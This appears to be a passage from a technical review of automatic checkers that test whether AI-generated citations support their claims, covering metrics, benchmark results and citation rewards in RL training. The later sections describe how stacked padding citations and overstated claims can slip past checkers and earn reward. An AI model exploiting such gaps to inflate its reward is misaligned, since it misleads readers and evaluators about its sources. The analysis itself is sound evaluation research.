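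Rewriting can also damage a claim. When Jeong re-extracted the claims that a bug had reduced to bare fragments, the judges rejected only 20.4% of them, so roughly four in five of the original rejections were false alarms.

Removing author names causes a subtler problem. Haan's system turns "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". This helps with searching the paper, but it also presents one team's finding as a general fact. A strict judge could then reject the claim for an overstatement that the checker introduced.

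### Deciding which citation covers which sentence

Liu, Zhang and Liang point out that a citation after two sentences may cover both or only the last. A checker that assumes it covers only the last will treat the first as uncited, while one that assumes it covers both will reject the citation if the first sentence was just background.

Han and colleagues use a language model to find the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on. The checker then tests the sentence against the citations of those earlier sentences as well as its own. In their example, the writer cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next paragraph adds, without a citation, that the higher efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms, so the checker tests this claim against the earlier source. Han and colleagues argue that a mistaken link does little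 harm because the source still has to support the claim. That requirement prevents false passes but not false alarms. A laboratory paper may contain nothing about land, and the checker would then report a failure even though the writer was only drawing an inference.

Several citations in one sentence create a different problem. The extraction prompt in *ReportBench* (2025) copies the sentence once for each link. Liu, Zhang and Liang describe a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with a different page supporting each benefit. A judge that checks the whole sentence against one page at a time will find that neither page fully supports it, even though the two together do. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) avoids this by giving each citation only its own part of the sentence. Citations for the same point share that text, and the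 program also records any neighboring sentences that rely on the same source.

### Claim normalization

He and colleagues proposed claim normalization in August 2026 as a repair for the rewriting step. Their system has GPT-5-mini rewrite the citing sentence before anything searches the source. It applies three operations in a fixed order:

1. **Scope delimitation** keeps only the part that the citation should support, by default the clause or clauses just before it. It removes the writer's own motivations, implications and extensions.
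2. **Perspective alignment** makes "The study" the subject. He and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes failed to connect a phrase such as "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report" with the paper they were checking.
3. **Proposition consolidation** puts everything that the source should support into one sentence, joined by "and", so that the judge doesn't overlook part of it.

Suppose an answer says, "Hospitals should build walking paths, because nurses who walk daily report better sleep and take fewer sick days," and cites the nurse survey. The normalized claim is "The study found that nurses who walk daily report better sleep and take fewer sick days." This leaves out the recommendation about paths, so the survey no longer has to support it, but the survey still doesn't support the part about sick days.

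Normalizing the claims helps mostly by improving the search for evidence. When a language model searched the cited papers with the original sentences, it found about 50% of the evidence that human annotators had marked, compared with 64% when it used the normalized claims. Showing the normalized claim to the final classifier helped much less. The whole process costs a little over one cent per citation, nearly all of it for searching the full text.

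Scope delimitation could also hide the overstatements that a support check should catch. He and colleagues list generalizations among the additions to separate from the supported content. If an answer says, "Nurses who walk daily report better sleep, so walking improves everyone's sleep," the rewriting model, which has not yet seen the source, might drop the second half as the writer's own inference, and the citation would pass.

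### Fetching the source and finding the passage

The checker may fail to open a source. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge that "Failed acquisition is not contradiction" and provides a separate verdict for insufficient material. This avoids blaming the writer for a paywall, but it can leave many citations unchecked. Mocan and colleagues could obtain the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, with 86% available to them in computer science and physics but 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy.

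A successful download may still be the wrong document. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that compares the file's title, an author's surname, the DOI (a permanent identifier) and the year with the reference, and tries to detect landing pages served instead of the paper. Mocan and colleagues use a similar check, yet only 93% of their downloaded files matched the cited work. Judging a claim against a mismatched file would make a sound citation look like a wrong-source citation.

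A checker that reads only part of a source can raise a false alarm or give a false pass. It may reject a sound claim because the supporting fact is missing from the truncated page or abstract it read. It may also accept a claim that the full text would rule out. If the abstract of the nurse survey said that walking improves sleep, and only the full text explained that nobody had measured sleep or tested cause and effect, a checker that read only the abstract would accept the overstated claim.

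Full-text systems have to find the relevant passage in a much longer document. Haan's system splits each paper into overlapping 512-character chunks, searches them by meaning and by keyword, and reranks the results with another model. Chunks this short can separate a finding from its conditions. The system by He et al. gives a language model all the sentences in the paper and lets it select up to ten. Because the model may paraphrase what it selects, a program matches its output to the original sentences and discards anything without a match. Without this step, the judge could accept a claim based on evidence that the paper doesn't contain.

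Newer systems often skip the separate search. The default version of Ref Verifier gives the whole cited paper to one language model, which selects the passages and reaches a verdict in a single request. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also gives its judge the complete PDF. A model given the whole paper can still miss the right passage. In Mocan and colleagues' tests on full papers, the marked evidence was among the top three passages 68% of the time, almost the same as the 69% from their best search method. With abstracts, the figure was 98%.

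Whole documents also cost more to process. Han and colleagues cut the cost by nearly three quarters by sending only relevant passages instead of full pages, but lost some accuracy. They had already saved a similar proportion by checking up to 20 claims against the same page in one request, which slightly improved accuracy.

### Asking for a verdict

ALCE uses an entailment classifier called TRUE, a language model with 11 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on pairs of texts. The classifier takes the cited passages, joined together, as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. It outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Using a fixed classifier makes results easy to reproduce, but it cannot record partial support. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to identify partial support and got poor results.

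Current systems use stronger LLM judges with more possible verdicts. *CompareDR* has the judge choose between supported, partial, contradicted and insufficient material. The prompt requires it to preserve conditions, dates and denominators, and to count a source as partial if it supports only one component of the claim. Several sources can jointly support a claim, but the judge must not fill in missing premises.

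The verdicts available to a judge can cause errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses "supported", "weakly supported", "partially supported", "contradicted" and "unrelated". None of these obviously fits the night-shift paper, which is on topic and contradicts nothing but doesn't show that walking helps. A judge that has to choose one might settle on "weakly supported". Ref Verifier has "not enough information" for such cases.

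### Citation recall and citation precision

To combine the verdicts, Gao and colleagues calculate two scores. Let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the passages that statement $s_i$ cites, and let $\phi(p, s)$ be the classifier's output for premise $p$ and statement $s$. A statement has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and

$$\phi(\mathrm{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i), s_i) = 1$$

where concat joins the passages into one text. Otherwise its recall is 0. The average over all statements is the share that their cited sources, taken together, fully support.

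Citation precision applies to individual citations and uses a leave-one-out rule. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Precision is the average score over all citations.

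The stacked version of the nurse example cites the survey, the night-shift paper and the walking-distance paper. Together the three entail the claim, so recall is 1. The survey supports the claim alone, so it counts as relevant. The night-shift paper is irrelevant because it does not support the claim alone, and the survey still supports the claim without it. The walking-distance paper is irrelevant for the same reason, so precision is 1 in 3. Adding the ship-hull paper and another tangential one brings the number of padding papers to four and lowers precision to 1 in 5.

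With a perfect classifier, the versions would score as follows:

| Version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Wrong source | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| On topic but unsupporting | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Stacked, two padding papers | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Stacked, four padding papers | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Partly supporting | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Overstated | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Unused source | 1 | 1 of 1 |

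The stacked versions get a perfect score on a check that measures only recall. Liu, Zhang and Liang illustrate this with an imaginary answer that cites every page on the internet for each statement. ALCE allows at most three citations per statement, which limits the padding but doesn't remove it. Precision alone isn't enough either, since an answer with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1. Many researchers therefore combine the two using their harmonic mean, called F1, which is about 0.33 for the version with four padding papers.

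A survey that supports half the claim and an unrelated paper about ship hulls both score zero. Xu, Qi and colleagues object that a partly supporting source still helps the reader, especially if no better one is available.

### The dispute over corroborating citations

Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize writers for citing more than one good source. If two papers each fully support a claim, both pass the leave-one-out rule, because it only fails a source that cannot support the claim alone. The rule runs into problems when sources overlap and each supports only part of the claim.

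Suppose an answer includes the claim that nurses who walk daily report better sleep and take fewer sick days. It cites the nurse survey, a second survey with the same result about sleep, and a study of absence records that supports the part about sick days. No single source supports the whole claim, but the three together do. If the checker removes the first survey, the second still supports the part about sleep, so the checker counts the first as irrelevant. It counts the second as irrelevant for the same reason. Only the absence study passes, so precision is 1 in 3, the same as for the stacked version with two useless papers.

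Gao and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in an appendix. When they compared ALCE with human annotators, about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant were false alarms. Liu, Zhang and Liang's human procedure handles the case better. Annotators mark whether each citation fully supports the claim, partly supports it or does not support it. A partly supporting citation counts if all the citations together support the claim and none does so alone. Under this rule, all three papers about nurses would pass. Gao and colleagues could not automate the rule because they knew of no model that could recognize partial support.

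Qian and colleagues raised the objection again in 2024 and proposed a new definition. A citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if adding it to some of the other citations makes them sufficient when they were not before. Both sleep surveys now pass, because the absence study cannot support the whole claim alone but can with either survey. The night-shift paper in the stacked version still fails because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

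Their printed formula requires that the citation and some of the others together support the statement, but it omits the definition's condition that those others must be insufficient by themselves. A program that followed the formula literally would call both the night-shift paper and the nurse survey relevant because the pair supports the claim, and it would let every padding paper pass in the same way.

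The reported results also don't fit the definition in words, under which precision should never fall below ALCE's. Any citation that ALCE accepts either supports the statement alone or completes a set that was insufficient without it, and the new definition accepts both kinds. Precision rose in many cases, for example from 24.87% to 47.24% for GPT-3.5-turbo on ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit. But on the WebGLM-QA dataset it fell for all six fine-tuned models, for example from 79.84% to 75.94% for Llama-2-7B. One possible cause is that the program never tested a citation together with *all* the others, so it would reject two sources that support a claim only together. Anyone who reuses this metric should implement the definition in words and test it on a stacked citation.

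Qian and colleagues report both versions of precision because they think the better choice depends on whether readers want few citations or a comprehensive set. Xu, Qi and colleagues treat a redundant citation as a fault, but a smaller one than a misleading citation.

Benchmarks that compare citations with an answer key can penalize corroborating evidence even more directly. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found 71 pieces of evidence in long documents that each supported a fact on their own but were missing from the key. Of these, 45 were in a different form from the keyed evidence, such as a sentence restating a chart. A model that cited that sentence would lose points for a valid citation.

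*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) drops the leave-one-out rule. It defines precision as the share of cited passages that contain information relevant to the statement, and scores recall as 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well all the passages together support it. The overlapping sleep surveys would both pass, and a statement claiming both better sleep and fewer sick days would get a recall of 0.5 if it cited only the nurse survey. But the night-shift paper could also pass, because a judge could easily decide that a paper about nurses' sleep contains relevant information.

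## How well support checks catch each kind of failure

A support check can be expected to catch a ship-hull paper cited for a claim about nurses' sleep, and to struggle with a claim that slightly overstates its source. The published evidence mostly fits this expectation, but it is limited despite the many accuracy figures. Most tests combine all the failures, and none of those below gives a catch rate for overstated claims alone. The tests do show that checkers make many of their mistakes around partial support, where they pass some bad citations and reject many good ones.

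### ALCE against human annotators

In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested ALCE's automatic verdicts by paying people to judge the same citations. They used 100 examples from ELI5 and ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with answers from three systems. ALCE's verdicts matched the annotators' 85.1% of the time on citation recall (whether the cited passages together support a statement) and 77.6% on citation precision (whether a single citation contributes anything).

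| Fault | Share of faults that ALCE caught | Share of ALCE's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passages do not fully support the statement | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| The citation is irrelevant | 75.6% | 66.1% |

The first row covers everything from a wrong source to an overstatement, so it doesn't show which faults went undetected. The second row is the closest to a measurement for stacked citations. ALCE did worse there because the annotators accepted partial support, which its classifier can't recognize.

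ALCE's false passes and false alarms nearly cancelled out for ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, so its average citation recall of 75.3% was close to the annotators' 74.7%. The errors stop cancelling out when someone selects answers by their ALCE score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. ALCE's figure rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but the annotators' figure rose by only 4.6 points, to 79.3%. Selection worked better on ELI5, where ALCE's figure rose by 10.2 points and the annotators' by 8.9.

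### Sources that give no support at all

Current checkers are very good at catching citations that give no support, at least for simple facts. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families answer questions about long business and legal documents and cite a page for each claim. Their checker, also called AtomCite, has a language model read both the text and an image of the cited page. After two annotators audited the test set, it contained 1,909 bad citations and 450 good ones.

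AtomCite caught between 97.3% and 98.6% of the bad citations, depending on which company's model ran it. It also rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of the good ones. Every bad citation that it missed was a case of partial support. The annotators looked at all the citations that AtomCite had accepted against the automatic labels, and found none that they both considered completely unsupported. (They disagreed with each other about roughly 58 of the 608 disputed citations, which the researchers left out.)

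The wrong pages in this test came from the same document as the right ones, so they usually shared a subject and often a letterhead. They were more like the night-shift paper than the ship-hull paper, so the test suggests that on-topic citations that don't support the claim are not especially hard to catch. But the claims were mostly details such as a name or a figure on a form, and the checker only had to see whether the page contained them. Checking that a research paper doesn't contain a finding takes more work, because a finding can appear in several places and in different words.

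In a second test, Qian, Wang and colleagues planted errors on purpose. The 928 claims included 362 with the wrong page, 113 with an unsupported addition, 82 that had nothing to do with the document, and 53 with a changed name or number. The 82 foreign claims are the closest match to a wrong source. AtomCite let through 5% to 6% of all the planted errors, but the researchers don't break this down by type. They also ran other checkers on the same claims:

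| Checker | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| AtomCite | 93.0% to 93.7% |
| The automatic version of CiteEval | 88.2% to 89.0% |
| One direct question to a language model | 81.8% to 88.4% |
| HHEM, MiniCheck and LettuceDetect, small models trained to detect unsupported text | 81.7% to 83.9% |
| AlignScore and a general entailment classifier | 72.8% to 76.0% |
| ALCE's method, with a smaller classifier than the original | 70.3% |
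| Rejecting every citation | 65.7% |

The last row follows from the mix of claims, since only 318 of the 928 had good citations. It makes the 70.3% for ALCE's method look much less impressive. The comparison favors AtomCite because the specialized detectors and ALCE's method could read only the text that software had extracted from scanned pages, which often omits stamps, handwriting and the structure of tables. On a separate set of legal questions that used ordinary text, AtomCite gave the correct verdict for about 92% of 2,687 claim-citation pairs.

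A high catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. When AtomCite had only the extracted text, it caught 99.7% to 99.8% of the natural errors, more than the full version, but it also rejected 44% to 49% of the good citations.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six LLM judges scored 624 pairs of claims and sources separately for relevance and factual support. At least one judge disagreed with the others on 263 of the relevance decisions but on only 115 of the support decisions, which seems to contradict the idea that topic is easier to judge than support.

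They split over relevance most often when the source was on the right topic but the claim was factually wrong. For instance, one claim in the set describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is obviously on topic, but a judge that has noticed the mistake may mark it down for relevance too, and the criterion doesn't clearly rule that out. The disagreement is therefore probably due to a vague criterion and gives no reason to think that ship-hull papers slip through.

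### Stacked citations

ALCE's 2023 figures are still the most direct evidence on padding. At those rates, for every 100 irrelevant citations in a set of answers, ALCE's checker would flag about 76, along with about 39 citations that the annotators considered fine. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about one useful citation for every two useless ones.

The newer tests don't fill this gap, because most check one citation at a time. Haan acknowledges that his system scores each reference in a group separately. Papers that support a claim only as a group can therefore all be rated "partially supported". A checker like this can flag that the night-shift paper adds nothing to a claim about walking, but it can't determine whether the cited papers together are enough to support the claim.

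LLM judges can now return a verdict of partial support, so developers could automate the rule that Liu, Zhang and Liang gave to human annotators, which counts partly supporting citations only when no single source is enough. In the stacked nurse example, the rule would exclude the night-shift paper even if the judge mistakenly rated it as partly supporting, because the survey supports the claim alone. The rule would be less reliable for a claim that needs two sources, such as one about both sleep and sick days, because it would then depend on how well the judge recognizes partial support. The same mistake would cause the night-shift paper to be counted as a third supporting source.

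### Partial support

LLM judges recognize full support much more reliably than partial support. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares designs for judges that check answers against a reference. All the judges were right on 94% to 100% of the fully supported answers. On 200 partially supported answers to ASQA questions, switching between two designs changed accuracy by 14.5 points when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and by 33 points when Gemini Flash Lite was. A developer who tested only on fully supported answers would see almost none of this difference.

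The citations that AtomCite missed all partly supported their claims, but it still caught most citations of this kind. It missed about 27 to 52, depending on the model. The audit labeled 240 citations as partly supporting, and AtomCite had caught any that the audit left unlabeled, so it must have caught at least 78% of the partly supporting citations.

One remedy is to split each claim into single facts and accept it only if every fact passes, but when Qian, Wang and colleagues tried this, false alarms rose with the number of facts. The false-alarm rate was about 10% for claims with one fact, 31% for those with two, and 79% for those with three or more. They attribute the rise to small errors that add up, but that can't be the whole explanation, because independent errors of 10% per fact would produce false alarms on only 19% of claims with two facts and 27% of claims with three. Claims with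 several facts are probably also harder to split, or contain facts that make little sense alone.

Checking the claims whole reduced false alarms and lowered the catch rate by only 1 to 2 points. AtomCite therefore checks claims whole by default and splits them only when a user wants to know which part failed.

The splitting version also did poorly on AttributionBench, an older benchmark in which each claim either is or isn't attributable to its source. On a balanced sample of 500 items, it was right 70.2% of the time when partial support counted as a failure and 77.0% when it counted as a pass. Under the stricter rule, it accepted only about half of the claims labeled attributable. For half of the attributable claims it rejected, it had verified some of the facts but not all of them. The benchmark's labels are more lenient than the checker, and it is debatable which is wrong.

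Scientific citations show the same problem on a larger scale. Mocan and colleagues tested Ref Verifier's verdicts on four public datasets. They gave it the right passages, so search errors couldn't affect the results. Ref Verifier can return "partially supported", but the datasets have no such label, so the researchers scored the results twice, counting that verdict first as "supported" and then as "not enough information".

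| Dataset | Accuracy if partial counts as supported | Accuracy if partial counts as not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, expert-written claims with abstracts | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance, with refuted claims written by a language model | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity, real biomedical citations with full papers | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal, with errors constructed by researchers | 66% | 39% |

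Both columns use the same verdicts and differ only in how "partially supported" is counted. Accuracy on Citation-Integrity drops by 40 points, so at least 40% of the test citations must be ones that the annotators judged accurate and Ref Verifier labeled "partially supported". Someone who treated every "partially supported" verdict as a bad citation would reject many good ones.

Ref Verifier did the same thing on eight real manuscripts. It matched a human annotator's verdict on 71% of 145 citations. In most of the disagreements, it chose "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported", which happened for 25 of 118 claims. If those 118 are all the claims that the annotator marked as supported, which seems the most likely reading, a program that always answered "supported" would have matched the annotator on 81% of the citations. Such a program would catch no bad citations, so overall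 accuracy is a poor measure when most of the citations are good.

Better models and better evidence both improve checks on scientific papers. On 100 citations from Citation-Integrity, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 59% and 65%, and the newer GPT-5.6-terra scored 72% to 73%. When Ref Verifier had to find the passages itself, GPT-5.6-terra's score fell to between 59% and 64%. On the business documents, however, AtomCite worked about as well with cheaper models from the same three families as with the expensive ones, at roughly a third of the price.

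He and colleagues tested classifiers on 144 citations from information science. They scored the classifiers only on distinguishing accurate citations, minor errors and major errors, so the results don't show whether unrelated papers are easier to catch than peripheral ones. The best fully automatic setup reached a macro F1 of 0.69 out of a possible 1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and averages the three classes, so the rarer errors count as much as the accurate citations. When people rewrote the claims and selected the evidence, leaving GPT-5-mini to give only the verdict, the score was still only 0.75.

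Haan's fine-tuned models reached about 66% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.50 when sorting 112 citations into four classes. The labels came from GPT-4.1, so these scores measure how closely the small models match GPT-4.1's labels. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of about 84%, but this measure is lenient because it gives partial credit for near misses. A model that was wrong by exactly one step on every citation would still score 67%.

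A general language model may not always be the best judge. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares judges on SEAHORSE, a collection of human ratings of summaries, and finds that a smaller model trained for the task was better at recognizing whether a summary is attributable to its source. But according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), automatic scorers, including trained ones such as MiniCheck, don't reliably do well on one dataset just because they do well on another.

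### Why overstatement is hard

An overstated claim can use almost the same words as an accurate one. Suppose that the nurse survey reports, "Nurses who walked daily reported better sleep," and adds in its discussion, "Walking may improve nurses' sleep." Small edits produce claims that go beyond this:

| What changes | Claim |
|---|---|
| Population | People who walk daily report better sleep. |
| Reported sleep becomes actual sleep | Nurses who walk daily sleep better. |
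| Association becomes cause | Daily walking makes nurses report better sleep. |
| The hedge disappears | Walking improves nurses' sleep. |

Shared wording can't be the only difficulty for a language model, because the contradicted claim also differs from the accurate one by a single word, "worse". But that word conflicts with a sentence in the survey, and the overstated claims may not conflict with any. The survey might never state that its result applies only to nurses, or that walking might not be the cause, so the judge has to infer these limits from the method, a single questionnaire at one hospital.

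The judge also has to decide how much detail a writer may leave out. "Nurses who walked daily reported better sleep" doesn't mention that there were 120 nurses or that they all worked in the same place. Most readers would accept those omissions, but leaving out "nurses" would change who the claim is about. A judge that is strict about every omission will reject good citations, which may be part of what happened with Ref Verifier. Reviewers who tried it often complained that it gave a verdict of "partially supported" because of minor differences in terminology.

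*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) is the best available study of the failures that remain when a citation has to quote its source. It tests models that support clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, which a program can compare with the source. An LLM judge found that the quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the cited claims, depending on the model. Quotes that gave no support or contradicted the claim were rare, and for most models nearly all the shortfall was partial support. The paper sorts these shortfalls into unsupported additions, like the nurses' sick days, and problems of causality, scope and strength, which are forms of overstatement.

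So exact quotation removes most of the crude failures but leaves many of the subtle ones. But these results measure how models cite, and they rely on a judge whose ability to spot overstatement is also in question. The true share of fully supported claims is lower than measured if the judge misses some overstated claims, and higher if it is too strict about shortening.

The usual scoring rules make overstatement even harder to measure. Ref Verifier's "partially supported" verdict covers minor overstatements and shifts in scope, so if a developer counts that verdict as a pass, an overstated claim will pass even when the checker has labeled it correctly. Citation-Integrity's class of refuted claims includes oversimplifications and weakly substantiated claims as well as direct contradictions. Mocan and colleagues report that their checker often labeled claims in this class "partially supported",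 which is reasonable for an oversimplified claim but counts as a mistake under both of their scoring rules.

Overstatement is therefore plausibly hard to catch, and the trouble with partial support also suggests this. However, none of these studies tested a checker on confirmed overstatements and reported how many it found.

### When a failed check means an incomplete citation

A support check tests whether a source supports a claim, so a claim can fail the check and still be true. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) measured the difference between unsupported and false claims in a setting where a program can determine whether one statement follows from others. They used P-FOLIO, a set of short logic problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. For each step, the writer listed the premises or earlier steps it relied on, which amounts to a citation.

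The language model o3-mini translated the steps into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether each step followed from what its writer had cited. Of the 1,305 steps it checked, 230 failed. Ansari and Liza retested the failed steps against all the original premises of the problem, and 191 passed. In those 191 steps, the writers had drawn conclusions that the problem supported but had cited the wrong premises or too few of them.

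In one problem, premise 1 states that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician. Premise 2 states that he was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concludes that some German politician was a member of both, and cites only premise 2. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the premises, $c$ is the conclusion, and $\models$ means "entails", then

$$P_2 \not\models c, \qquad P_1 \not\models c, \qquad P_1 \land P_2 \models c$$

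The conclusion is correct, but premise 2 never mentions that Schmidt was German or a politician, so the citation is incomplete.

Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 failures by hand. They attributed 21 to reasoning errors by the people who wrote the solutions, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to errors in the dataset. Human reasoning errors therefore caused only about 9% of the 230 failed checks. In a random sample of 50 steps that passed, the translation was faithful for 46.

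The figure of 191 out of 230 shouldn't be applied to research reports. A logic problem has a short, complete list of premises, and Ansari and Liza kept only problems whose formal versions worked properly. Claims in a research report depend on a whole literature, and a language model can also invent a claim that nothing supports. But the distinction still applies. If an answer states that nurses who walk daily report better sleep and take fewer sick days, and cites only the survey, the check will fail whether the part about sick days is invented or comes from a real study that the writer forgot to cite. The vaccine answer cited an eye study, but its efficacy figure was roughly right.

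A checker can sometimes tell these cases apart by searching nearby pages. When a cited page fails the check, AtomCite searches up to two pages on either side and proposes a replacement if it finds support there. On the natural errors, between 51% and 59% of its proposed replacements were pages known to contain the evidence. The true figure may be higher, because the list of known pages was incomplete.

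### Disagreement between annotators

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with someone's labels, and people don't always agree on the labels. Suppose two annotators agree on 89% of a set of citations, as Qian, Wang and colleagues' annotators did on the 608 citations that AtomCite had disputed. A checker that gave the same verdicts as the first annotator would score 89% against the second. A score of 89% on that set could therefore mean that the checker makes mistakes, or that it is as good as a person but applies a slightly different standard for what counts as support.

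Researchers often drop citations their annotators disagree about. Qian, Wang and colleagues sent annotators the citations whose labels a checker had disputed, then dropped 109 of them, which was 12% of those sent and 4% of the whole pool. Dropping these citations makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes some of the hardest cases, so AtomCite's 97% to 99% catch rate applies to citations with a fairly clear answer.

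For scientific papers, He and colleagues' annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.752 on the three classes used to score the classifiers. Kappa and macro F1 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how far a checker falls short of human performance. But a checker can't be expected to approach a perfect score on labels that annotators themselves disagree about. Ref Verifier's 71% on real manuscripts can't be compared with human agreement even this loosely, because only one person labeled the citations. One of the 11 reviewers who tried the tool would have changed about a third of its "partially supported" verdicts to "supported".

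The small samples add uncertainty. An accuracy of 71% measured on 145 citations has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the margin for Haan's 112 citations is about 9 points.

Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 independently label 160 items from AttributionBench, 40 from each of four sources. The results support using the models' labels to corroborate human labels only for the easiest source, which consists of short factual answers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single checker's verdict as uncertain.

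Bad labels can reverse the ranking of two checkers. Qian, Wang and colleagues first labeled their natural errors with a program, which marked a citation as wrong if its page wasn't on a list of pages known to contain the answer. By those labels, AtomCite caught 79% to 82% of the errors, and the version without page images caught 89% to 90%. The annotators then found that 450 of the 2,468 supposed errors were good citations to pages missing from the list. The version without images had been getting credit for rejecting these good citations. With the corrected labels, AtomCite was right on about 97% of the citations and the other version on about 91%.

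## Turning the check into a training reward

A mistake by a support checker makes a benchmark's reported score slightly wrong. But if a developer uses the same check as a training reward, each bad citation it passes makes the model a little more likely to write another one like it.

Most recent systems of this kind train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group of answers to the same question:

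$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a citation reward on a question where every answer cites equally badly.

### Rewarding single citations

An early design took its rewards from the ALCE benchmark. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B with one reward for correct answers and two for citations. A sentence earned +0.2 if ALCE's entailment classifier found that the cited passages supported it, and −0.2 if not. Each citation earned another +0.2 or −0.2, depending on whether it passed ALCE's leave-one-out rule. The training program attached each reward to the place in the text that had earned it, such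 as the closing bracket of a citation. This nearly always worked better than combining the rewards into one for the whole answer.

On the ELI5 questions, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and citation precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. These gains probably overstate the improvement, because the same classifier supplied the training rewards and the test scores. Even when Gao and colleagues just picked the best of four answers by ALCE's score, that score rose more than the human annotators' scores did.

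Huang and colleagues also read 30 of the trained model's answers and sorted the citation errors. They reported percentages, which probably correspond to 19 errors. In 12 the model misread the passages it cited, in 6 it added irrelevant citations, and in 1 it mixed up two passages.

### DR Tulu's reward for a single claim

DR Tulu is a small research agent that searches the web and the scientific literature, then writes a report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2026) trained it from the open model Qwen3-8B, first on about 16,000 worked examples and then with GRPO. Rubrics written for each question score the report's content, and smaller rewards cover its format, the number of searches and the citations.

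The citation reward starts by splitting the report into claims. For each claim $c$, an LLM judge reads all the cited snippets joined into one text and gives two scores. The support score $r(c)$ is 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The relevance score $p(c)$ is 1 if the text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. The reward combines them with a harmonic mean, which is 0 if both scores are 0:

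$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

If a claim has no citation, its relevance score is 1 and the judge decides whether it needs a source. The support score is then 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. For a report with $n$ claims, the citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} f(c) + 0.4 \cdot V$$

where $V$ is the share of cited identifiers that exist, or 0 if there are no citations. "Exist" has a narrow meaning here: the identifier has to belong to a snippet that the agent retrieved while working on the question. A real paper that the agent never found would fail.

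Suppose that an answer consists of one claim from the nurse example. If the claim overstates the survey and the judge calls it partly supported, then

$$f(c) = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.4 = 0.8$$

The table gives the rewards for the other versions and what the two 2024 citation rewards would total if their classifier made no mistakes.

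| Version | DR Tulu (0 to 1) | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Stacked, four padding papers | 1.0, if the padding does not distract the judge | −0.4 |
| Overstated, judged partly supported | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| On topic but unsupporting | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong source | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| No citation where one is needed | 0 | −0.2 |

DR Tulu's reward does not penalize stacking because the judge treats the survey and the padding as one text, and that combined text supports the claim and is relevant to it. The 2024 design deducts 0.2 for each of the four padding papers.

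The relevance score rarely changes the result. If the judge finds no support, $f(c)$ is 0 whatever the relevance. If it finds some support, it is unlikely to call the same text irrelevant. A paper on ship hulls and a paper on nurses' night shifts therefore get the same 0.4, although a reader would spot the ship-hull paper much more easily. The harmonic mean also raises the reward for partial support, turning a support score of 0.5 into 0.67.

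The two designs also differ in whether a bad citation scores higher than no citation. Compared with the same answer without a citation, an answer that cites the night-shift paper scores 0.4 higher under DR Tulu's reward and 0.2 lower under the 2024 reward.

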